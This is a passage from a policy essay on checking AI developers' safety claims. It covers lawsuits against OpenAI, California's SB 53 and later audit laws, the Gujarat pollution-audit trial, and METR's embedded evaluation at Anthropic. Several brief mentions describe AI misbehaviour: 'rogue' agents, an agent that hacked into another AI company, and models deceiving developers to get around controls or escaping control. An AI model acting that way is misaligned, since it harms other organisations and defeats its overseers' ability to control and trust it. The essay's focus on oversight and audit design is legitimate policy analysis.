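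Checking such a figure is possible but takes a lot of work. To be 95% confident that severe errors occur less than once in 100,000 summaries, a reviewer needs to read about 300,000 summaries without finding one. At five minutes each, that takes 25,000 hours, or about 12 years of one person's full-time work. A hospital can't do this before it signs a contract, but it can ask whether anybody has. The definition of "severe" matters as much as the count, since a company that includes only life-threatening errors will report a much lower rate than one that includes every wrong dose.

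The disclosure duty applies only when Pieces advertises a measurement. If the company stopped using numbers and called its product "highly accurate", it would not have to explain a method.

### The states' case against OpenAI

The lawsuits against OpenAI mostly concern claims of this vaguer sort. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in their own state's courts. According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), they allege that it promoted ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing risks such as reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. The states want civil penalties and orders against misleading safety claims, and some want OpenAI to delete personal data it collected from minors.

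The states also allege that OpenAI misled users about the adequacy of its safety testing while weakening safeguards to raise revenue, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. In a statement included in Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*, Idaho's attorney general, Raúl Labrador, said that people who believed ChatGPT put safety first used it more, which brought OpenAI personal data, subscriptions, advertising and an early lead in the market. These benefits are the gain from lying in the honesty condition, and on the states' account they are very large.

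OpenAI answers that it has added protections for different ages, parental controls and break reminders, and that no system is perfect but it will keep improving these measures. It wants to work with the states on rules for AI. The states also accuse it of letting "rogue" AI agents endanger other companies and the public. OpenAI said it was reviewing its misaligned models and had found nothing comparable to an incident discovered in July, in which an agent hacked into another AI company.

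Some of the allegations may concern the period before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states reply that extra safeguards don't show that the chatbot is safe now.

Florida sued OpenAI in June. Its complaint opens with a page on which OpenAI describes ChatGPT as "built with safety in mind", followed by the words "Not so", according to LBC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over AI safety*. Texas sued in October. OpenAI replied that it had worked closely with experts to reduce risks and that safety standards should apply to the whole industry, as Fox 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* reports. Oregon filed a $2 billion suit in November, according to Konnath (2026), *OpenAI Hit With $2B Suit From Ore. Over Kid Safety Concerns*.

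These allegations are all unproven, and much will depend on how courts interpret OpenAI's phrases. OpenAI can point to safeguards it built. The states can argue that a parent who reads "built with safety in mind" will think the company tested the product for use by teenagers and found it safe. Test records would help decide between these readings. Florida alleges, for example, that OpenAI squeezed the safety evaluation of its GPT-4o model into one week to launch before Google. A state that sues can demand the records needed to check this, which customers can't do.

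A regulator may have to wait a long time for results from lawsuits like Florida's. OpenAI moved that case to federal court in July, and Florida asked to have it sent back. Seven weeks later, the federal judge had not ruled on that request, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. Such lawsuits therefore do little to help a regulator who has to decide on a release now, except by making developers fear a future penalty.

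That penalty can be large because consumer laws penalize each violation separately. A New Mexico jury found that Meta, the owner of Facebook, had violated the state's law 75,000 times, and at $5,000 per violation the penalty came to $375 million. Florida's limit is $10,000 for a willful violation, so the penalty for the same number of willful violations there could reach $750 million.

### What SB 53 makes developers say

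Consumer law punishes companies for misleading statements they chose to make. California's SB 53 also requires AI developers to make statements. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. He signed SB 53, which draws on that advice, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier developers", which have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law concentrates on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons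 of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks by an AI without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control.

A large frontier developer must produce four kinds of statement:

- A public safety framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, reduces them, protects its models from theft and uses outside evaluators. The developer must follow its framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
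- A public report with each new frontier model, with summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played.
- A confidential summary of the risks from using its own models internally, normally every three months, for California's Office of Emergency Services.
- A report of any "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

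Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but their public reports need only basic facts such as a model's release date and intended uses.

*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) points out that the threshold for reporting an incident is high. The incident generally has to cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. Without such harm, a developer must still report a model that deceives it to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception and materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anybody might not qualify, so the developer might never report it to the Office of Emergency Services.

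### What it forbids them to say

SB 53 bars every frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was also reasonable under the circumstances.

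The exception gives cautious developers less reason to stop making claims. It also brings SB 53 close to the substantiation rule, because a developer with no evidence will find it hard to argue that its claim was reasonable. But the developer has to make that argument only after the attorney general has shown that the statement was false or misleading. A bare claim of "no hidden goals" is hard to prove false. The attorney general might still argue that it was misleading if it implied more evidence than the developer had, though the law doesn't say so explicitly.

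Under SB 53, developers may black out trade secrets and information that could endanger security. They must describe what they removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. This preserves evidence for a later lawsuit, but the law gives no agency a standing right to read that text.

Nobody checks the statements routinely. The Office of Emergency Services reviews the incident reports it receives. Only the attorney general can sue over a false statement, and first has to find a reason to suspect one. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement to meet opponents' concerns (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). They also added the good-faith exception, removed whistleblower protection for contractors, and made the assessments of internal use confidential.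 California addressed auditors again in laws it passed in 2026.

Regulators are most likely to learn of a false safety claim from the developer's employees. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a substantial danger or a breach of the law. If such an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These rules make a lie more likely to be caught, but only if a protected employee knows about it.

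### What a million dollars deters

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or about 17.5 hours of revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer.

Suppose a false statement about test results lets a developer release a model a month early and earn an extra $50 million. Even if the attorney general were certain to discover it, a court would have to find 50 violations and impose the maximum penalty for each to cancel the gain. If the chance of discovery were one in four, it would take 200 violations for the expected penalty to equal the gain. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, and a false claim that appears in a framework, a model report and several quarterly summaries might count as only a handful.

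The penalty works better against minor exaggeration. If an exaggerated sentence in a model report is worth $100,000 to the developer, a one-in-ten chance of the maximum fine is enough to make it unprofitable. So SB 53 may keep the details of a report accurate but do little to deter a lie on which a release depends. An earlier version of the bill set the limit at $10 million, which would have reduced the 50 violations in the example to five.

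SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to smaller frontier developers, but its section on civil penalties names only large ones. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a model above the computing threshold and lie about the model's risks without facing a fine under the law.

SB 53 also gives the state no power comparable to suspending Cruise's permit, the penalty that hurt that company most. The attorney general can seek monetary penalties under the law but can't use it to halt a release.

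A lie can still cost a developer more than $1 million, because other laws also apply. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), three partners at the law firm Cooley, warn in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that investors and consumers can compare a company's compliance documents with its advertising and sue over any mismatch. They cite a count of 16 AI-related class actions by investors in 2025, up from about seven in 2023. For a developer with shareholders, the threat of such lawsuits may be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

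### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it had classed internally as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, publicly alleged that OpenAI had not implemented the safeguards its own framework required for such a model. That would breach SB 53, which had taken effect only weeks earlier.

OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and that it had not found this ability in testing. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work. It argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged violation was especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires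 so little. In effect, he said, a company must only choose its own plan, follow it and be honest about it. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law, but would not say whether it was investigating.

The dispute was possible only because OpenAI had published both a promise and an account of the release. An outsider like the Midas Project could compare the two and find an inconsistency, but it would have needed inside access to judge whether OpenAI's tests of autonomy were any good.

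### How much verification is in "trust but verify"?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom had requested, recommended a policy of "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study by the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 as an example of this approach. The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and requires them to disclose the evidence. Government bodies then verify their claims.

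The argument for requiring disclosure is that legislators may lock in ineffective rules if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. Disclosure produces evidence for better rules later while leaving companies free to change their methods. New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks.

Several contributors have ties to the subject. Scott Singer, the lead writer of the Carnegie study, was also a lead writer of the California report. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the California group, now works at the AI developer Anthropic, which supported SB 53. One adviser to the study has since joined OpenAI.

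The main objection had appeared a year earlier, in November 2025, when the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a model for a federal law. ARI argued that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also objected that the law sets no minimum standard. A developer could publish a framework explaining that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks they are unimportant, and it could abandon any commitment by publishing a new version.

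ARI quoted in its support the California report, which had also concluded that transparency alone is not enough and that independent verification is necessary. The Carnegie study accepts part of this criticism, writing that California "will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem". The remaining disagreement is largely over whether to enact disclosure requirements first. I think the case for doing so is good in a state that can amend its laws every year, but weaker for Congress, which might take a decade to add verification.

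ARI's description is more useful to a regulator deciding how far to believe a developer today. SB 53 requires developers to make written commitments, which investigators can test. Until someone tests those commitments, a summary of favorable results deserves only slightly more weight than it did before the law.

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to SB 53. The version the legislature first passed would also have required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated it down to a disclosure law. The final act requires faster incident reports than SB 53, and Pao and colleagues note that it explicitly bans materially false or misleading statements in the reports to regulators.

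The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks of their most powerful general-purpose models. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statements | Safety framework and a report with each new model | The same | Summaries of both, where needed to reduce risk |
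| Statements to the authorities | Quarterly summary of risks from internal use; incidents within 15 days | Quarterly summary of risk assessments; incidents within 72 hours | Full framework and model reports; incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who may check | No routine checks; attorney general can sue | New state office oversees developers; attorney general can sue | EU's AI Office can demand documents and test models; outside evaluators, with exceptions |
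| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU penalties come from the AI Act itself, which also allows fines for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million. If a lie is worth $50 million to that developer, a one-in-twelve chance of the full fine is enough to deter it, whereas a single maximum fine under SB 53 would not deter it even if detection were certain. The AI Office's power to demand inside access also raises the chance of detection, but only if the office uses it, and the office has far fewer specialists than the companies it oversees.

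### More truthful or merely vaguer?

A company can avoid liability for a false claim by having evidence, or by saying something that nobody can prove false. Pao and colleagues recommend both. They advise companies to document the factual basis for every AI-related claim before making it, as the substantiation rule requires. Citing the Cruise litigation, they also recommend using plain, nontechnical language in public and watching for words such as "all", "every" and "fully" that turn a general message into a testable one. They note that general statements about safety or responsible governance often count as puffery.

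SB 53 also gives companies a reason to say less. Its ban on false or misleading statements covers catastrophic risk, so an executive in an interview is safest avoiding the subject, even when a frank warning would help the public. Large developers can't stay silent altogether, because they must publish reports. But the law sets no particular standards for the reports' contents, and developers must follow their own frameworks, so those that want to protect themselves will tend to promise less.

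Whether these laws lead developers to publish specific safety claims depends on how readers interpret vague ones. Suppose that a model gives dangerous help once in every 1,000 attempts. The developer can publish that figure, which it must support with test results, or describe the model as "rigorously tested", which needs very little support. The developer does better with the vague phrase if customers and regulators assume that a rigorously tested model fails once in 10,000 attempts, but better with the number if they assume once in 100. A penalty for lying makes the number more credible but doesn't make readers more suspicious of the phrase.

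Legislators can choose the measure themselves so that they don't have to rely on readers. Federal rules do this by requiring a report of every driverless-car crash that may have hurt someone. California could likewise specify a set of tests and require each developer to publish its scores. A false score would be easier to prove than a false reassurance, and a missing one would be obvious. But tests go out of date quickly and developers can train models to do well on them, so a state agency would have to keep replacing them.

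## Gujarat's pollution audits: an experiment on who pays the auditor

California's legislators dropped independent audits from SB 53. Audits help a regulator only if the auditors report what they find, and an auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason not to. The best-known test of this problem is a two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The trial changed how some factories' pollution auditors got their work and their pay. Independent engineers then measured the same pollution to check the auditors' readings.

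### Audits that the regulator ignored

In 1995, farmers went to court over factory waste in an irrigation canal. In response, the Gujarat High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to undergo outside audits, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). (3ie funds evaluations of development programs and supported this one.) An auditor visited each plant in three seasons, measured the pollutants in its smoke and wastewater, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB), the state regulator.

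An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the GPCB could cancel the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports. But each plant still chose and paid its auditor. It could shop around for a lenient one and make payment depend on a favorable report, so a reputation for leniency brought auditors more business.

Low prices suggested that some auditors were not measuring anything. Plants that stayed under the old system during the trial paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit cost about $800 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200.

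The GPCB considered the audit reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. It did not trust them enough to base strong sanctions on them (Greenstone 2013). Industry asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the GPCB wasn't following up on them, but lost.

### What the trial changed

The trial covered all 473 small and medium-sized plants that needed these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers picked 233 at random for a reformed system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

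- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings, at the same places and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
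- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, engineers also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system. They did not warn the auditors or give the GPCB the results.

### Readings just under the limit

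Gujarat's limit for soot and dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 73% of plants emitted between 75% and 100% of that limit, and that 7% exceeded it. In the re-checks, 19% of plants were in that range and 59% were above the limit.

Clustering of this kind does not prove fraud, because plants might aim to pass by a small margin, or the government might have set a limit that suited them. But in either case the re-check results would have clustered in the same place, and they were widely spread. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, perhaps because it is cheaper to invent a passing number than to measure a very good one, and those plants got no credit for being clean.

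The table combines all the air and water pollutants. The first two rows come from the researchers' estimates. The last two follow from them and are upper limits, because they assume that auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the limit | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit when engineers re-measured | 56% | 62% |
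| Share of violations that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |
| Chance that a reported pass was a real one | 66% | 92% |

Under the reform, the gap between the first two rows, which measures false passes, fell by about 80%. The old audits caught at most 35% of violations, short of the 42% that makes an audit worth having in the approval example. A reported pass in those audits raised the chance that a reading was really within the limit from 56% to 66% at best, so the GPCB was right to give it little weight. After the reform, a pass raised that chance from 62% to as much as 92%.

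Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a pass at a plant under the reformed system than under the old one. The firms had not become more honest in general, so an auditor's good record elsewhere is weak evidence that its reports for paying clients are accurate.

The reform didn't end false reporting. Auditors still reported 39% of soot and dust readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks. Between 26% and 36% of plants, depending on the year and the group, filed no report, usually claiming that the rule did not apply to them, although the penalty on paper was closure. Under the old system, the dirtiest plants seem to have been especially likely not to file, which supports treating a missing report as a bad sign.

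### Why plants cleaned up

About six months after the last audits, engineers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reformed system (a standard deviation measures how much readings vary between plants). J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

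Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the small drop in air pollution could be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

The share of readings within the limit rose by only about three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants because the GPCB penalized them more severely. Closure notices and orders to cut off power made up less than 10% of the GPCB's actions against plants that exceeded the limit by less than half, but more than 70% of its actions against plants above ten times the limit. The GPCB had carried out such threats, disconnecting the utilities of about a tenth of the plants in the year before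 the trial.

Suppose a shutdown would cost a plant $40,000 and cleaning up would cost $10,000. If an accurate report brings a 70% chance of a shutdown, the plant expects to lose $28,000 by polluting, so it cleans up. If the chance is 10%, it expects to lose only $4,000, so it keeps polluting. Under the old system, the plant could buy a passing report and keep polluting in either case.

The GPCB could instead have kept ignoring the audits and inspected more plants itself, an approach the same researchers also tested. More frequent inspections improved compliance modestly, according to their grant summary on Grantome, but the GPCB had to inspect and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the audit reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. They call these figures tentative, partly because the figures count only the equipment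 that plants bought to reduce pollution. Even so, the GPCB's distrust of the old audits was justified but expensive, because better audits were available for a fairly small sum.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The two-year Gujarat trial of environmental audits can't show how much the source of the auditors' pay mattered. A common pool paid the auditors, but the plants also lost their choice of auditor, the auditors' work was re-checked, and they were later offered a bonus for accuracy. The trial was too small to test each change separately. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on AI audits, describes the trial as showing that auditors were more accurate when a common pool paid them, which is more specific than the trial supports.

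There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus itself helped. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the reformed system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. But every auditor in that system became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed that year could also explain the jump. The bonus is compatible with the advice in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an AI auditor's pay should not depend on the audit's results, because the Gujarat auditors earned it for matching the re-check, whether the plant passed or failed.

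The evidence that the re-checks helped is weaker. After engineers re-measured a plant under the old system, its auditor's firm became more accurate at plants of that kind, probably because it realised that someone might check those too. Extra money alone probably did little, because firms that earned the higher fee at some plants kept reporting false passes at others.

In theory, the parts depend on each other. Without re-checks, an auditor can collect the higher fee and still invent readings or take a bribe. If plants still choose their auditors, an auditor must weigh the risk of a re-check against the risk of losing the client. And if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, an auditor has a reason to skip it, even if the plant didn't choose the auditor.

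Better evidence on the choice of auditor comes from Italy, where auditors review every municipality's budget. The municipal council, which the mayor's party controlled, appointed these auditors until a 2011 law introduced a random draw. The switch left the rules on auditors' pay unchanged. Municipalities switched between 2012 and 2015, as their auditors' terms ended, so Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, could compare those that had switched with those still waiting.

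After the switch, debt repayments rose by 9% and net budget surpluses by 8%, mainly because municipalities collected more property tax. The improvement was larger where the last auditor under the old rules had been in a first term and could still be reappointed, which suggests that the hope of reappointment had made auditors lenient. The study measures the health of municipal budgets, so it is only indirect evidence that the auditors' reports became more accurate.

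Vannutelli reports in a newer summary that the effects were also larger when the auditor had more expertise, so choosing auditors at random may work less well in a field with few experts. It can also be unpopular with the people being audited. In 2019, Italy's large municipalities won back the right to choose the heads of their audit committees.

### What the result depended on

Two engineers can measure a pollutant's concentration with the same equipment at the same outlet, so the re-checks were cheap and hard to dispute. A 20% sample was enough to make cheating risky, because if an auditor invented ten readings, there was about an 89% chance that the engineers would re-measure at least one. The re-checks were also unannounced, whereas plants knew when their auditors were coming and could run their filters harder that day.

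The result also depended on the regulator acting on the violations that auditors reported. Plants whose violations rarely led to a shutdown barely cut their pollution, even when their audits were accurate. Accurate audits would probably have less effect under a law such as SB 53, which gives the state no power to stop a release.

Duflo and colleagues also warn that the benefits might fade after two years, for example if the engineers who did the re-checks began to collude with the auditors. Gujarat has not tested this, because it dropped the re-checks. In 2015 the GPCB adopted random assignment and fixed fees statewide. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that auditors' work would also be double-checked. But according to 3ie, as of 2019 officials were still reviewing the reports themselves instead of sending anyone to re-measure. Because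 the trial never tested random assignment without re-checks, its results may not apply to Gujarat's current system.

Other states adopted less of the reform. 3ie reports that regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered versions of it, but in 2019 plants there were still certifying their own compliance. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment of environmental auditors. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They require a designated agency to monitor auditors' performance but don't list re-measurement among its duties. They also mention audits that a project's owner assigns, so some owners may still be able to choose their auditors.

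### Carbon credits, where nobody can re-measure

A company can buy carbon credits to pay for projects that cut emissions elsewhere instead of cutting its own. The projects' developers hire the auditors who certify the cuts. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets Integrity Failures in the VCM* (2025) describes a 2025 study by Cary Coglianese and Cynthia Giles of 95 projects that earlier research had found to overstate their benefits. All 95 were registered with Verra, the largest issuer of such credits. About two thirds of the auditors still active in Verra's program had worked on at least one of them, so the failures were not limited to a few bad firms.

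Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* objects that the researchers deliberately picked bad projects from a register of 2,485. That is a fair objection to using the study to estimate how often audits fail. The study also has no comparison group of projects with independently chosen auditors, so it provides much weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial that client payment causes false reports. It still shows that many auditors approved bad projects.

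Giles and Coglianese (2025), in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, doubt that auditors can make offsets reliable. The number of credits a project deserves depends on what emissions would have been without it, which nobody can measure. Random assignment and payment from a central pool would remove an auditor's reason to please the client. But no engineer could repeat the reading two weeks later, so a regulator could not pay auditors for accuracy or penalise a generous estimate.

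An auditor can check an AI developer's reported refusal rate on a fixed list of requests by running the test again, much as a second auditor can take another reading from a chimney. A claim that a model has no hidden goals is harder to check, more like a claim that a carbon credit represents a real cut in emissions.

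## Outside auditors at AI companies in 2026

Most safety claims by frontier developers fall between these two, because the developer's own records would confirm or refute them. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders inspect some of these records, and California passed laws on who may do the inspecting.

### What an auditor would check

The most detailed plan for such inspections is *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January. Its 48 contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organizations that already test AI models and would probably do much of the auditing.

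Under this plan, the auditor verifies a company's claims about safety and security and compares its practices with its published policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit covers deliberate misuse (such as cyberattacks), unintended model behavior, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to chatbots. The auditor examines the whole company because a model can do harm before its release.

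The plan sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels according to how much the auditor must take on trust. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly reaches conclusions about one system. At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and assesses the risks of the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. A level 4 auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. The plan recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

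Auditors need more access at higher levels. They may have to examine a model's internal workings, the training process, how the company divides its computing power and the records of its safety decisions, and to interview staff. To protect secrets, a company could let a few auditors read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or give them an AI-written summary of it. Each finding would lapse once its assumptions no longer held, because a company can change a model within days of an audit.

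Level 1 is probably better at catching honest mistakes than lies, since a developer that wants to hide a bad result can leave it out of the files it provides. Suppose half of the unsafe developers in the approval example are mistaken and the other half are lying. An auditor who catches 70% of the mistakes but only 10% of the lies catches 40% of the unsafe systems, just under the 42% needed to make an audit worthwhile. If deeper access let the auditor catch 40% of the lies, the total would rise to 55%, and the public would gain 1.6 per applicant from approving the systems that passed.

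### California's rules for auditors

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI audits, SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, as Mondaq (2026), a legal news service, explains, although CBS News' headline was *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The CBS article quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, arguing that the state could not expect the industry to "simply grade its own homework".

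AB 1405 regulates anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law. From 2029, these auditors must register with a state agency. They may not accept an audit if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was responsible at the client for the subject of the audit. Each report must describe the audit's limits, the client's adherence to its own safety standards and the remedies for any deficiencies. The agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

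A study that asks how dangerous a developer's work is, and not whether it complies with California law, may fall outside these rules.

SB 813 creates a higher, optional tier of auditors called independent verification organizations, or IVOs. They must demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks and report every year on their methods, governance and funding. In a lawsuit over harm from a model, a developer's audit under this law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq calls the exact meaning unclear but suggests courts may treat the audit as a mitigating factor.

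That gives developers a reason to get an audit, but also to look for a lenient auditor. The independence rules bar some conflicts of interest but, unlike Gujarat's reform, don't change who picks or pays the auditor.

On September 18, Newsom issued an executive order that brought the deadlines forward by about a year. The agency must publish its criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027, and open the register of auditors during 2027 (Mondaq gives both May 1 and December 1 as the deadline). The order also gave the agency until November 16, 2026, to recommend, with help from national experts, whether California should go further. The options include placing IVOs inside frontier developers and having them verify the safety frameworks and reports that SB 53 requires, which no agency routinely checks now. The experts were also to consider a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models and incident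 reports that cover any loss of control over a model.

### The White House accord

The federal government settled for a voluntary pledge, a one-page document that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed at the White House on September 29. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding".

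The accord does not specify how the reviews should work, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, decide what to show it and keep the results private. A company could comply by hiring a consultant for one narrow test.

A signature on the accord is almost no evidence that a company is safe, because a careless company could sign it as easily as a careful one. But it will be easy to check whether a signatory has an outside evaluator a year from now, and anyone can point out the broken promise if it doesn't.

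### METR's team inside Anthropic

Anthropic had already gone further than the accord. On September 12, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development and promised to place outside evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would follow, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

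Amodei wrote that these evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as October 5 both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets. One of them thought Anthropic's position had changed by October 8. Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before decide what to conclude and publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones.

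On October 15, Anthropic announced its terms with METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do and whether developers can control them. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

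METR may publish its findings about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can redact passages that fall within narrow categories agreed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text.

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to a colleague who works on the same risks. It withholds the models' design because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share it when the stakes justify doing so. METR's other researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on different projects, cannot see the team's work.

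Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators post examiners inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Bank examiners also work for an authority that can order changes, whereas neither Reuters nor Clubic reports that Anthropic must act on METR's findings.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of terms for outside evaluators, and METR has the best. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. SecureBio, a nonprofit that specializes in biological risks, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

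### What the redactions removed

In November, METR published its first big report under deep access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI systems doing AI research probably caused most of the speedup. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's disclosure that redactions removed some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. The redacted findings included an analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration.

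Readers therefore know what METR concluded but can't follow all of its reasoning. They have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement, since METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer. But the episode is a weak test of whether Anthropic would let a damaging finding through, because a report that a company's research is speeding up may worry regulators but could please investors.

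In a May review, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the weight Anthropic placed on a survey about the use of its model, because of the sample size, the wording of the questions and people's known difficulty answering such surveys accurately. An auditor that merely wanted to please Anthropic would not have published this review.

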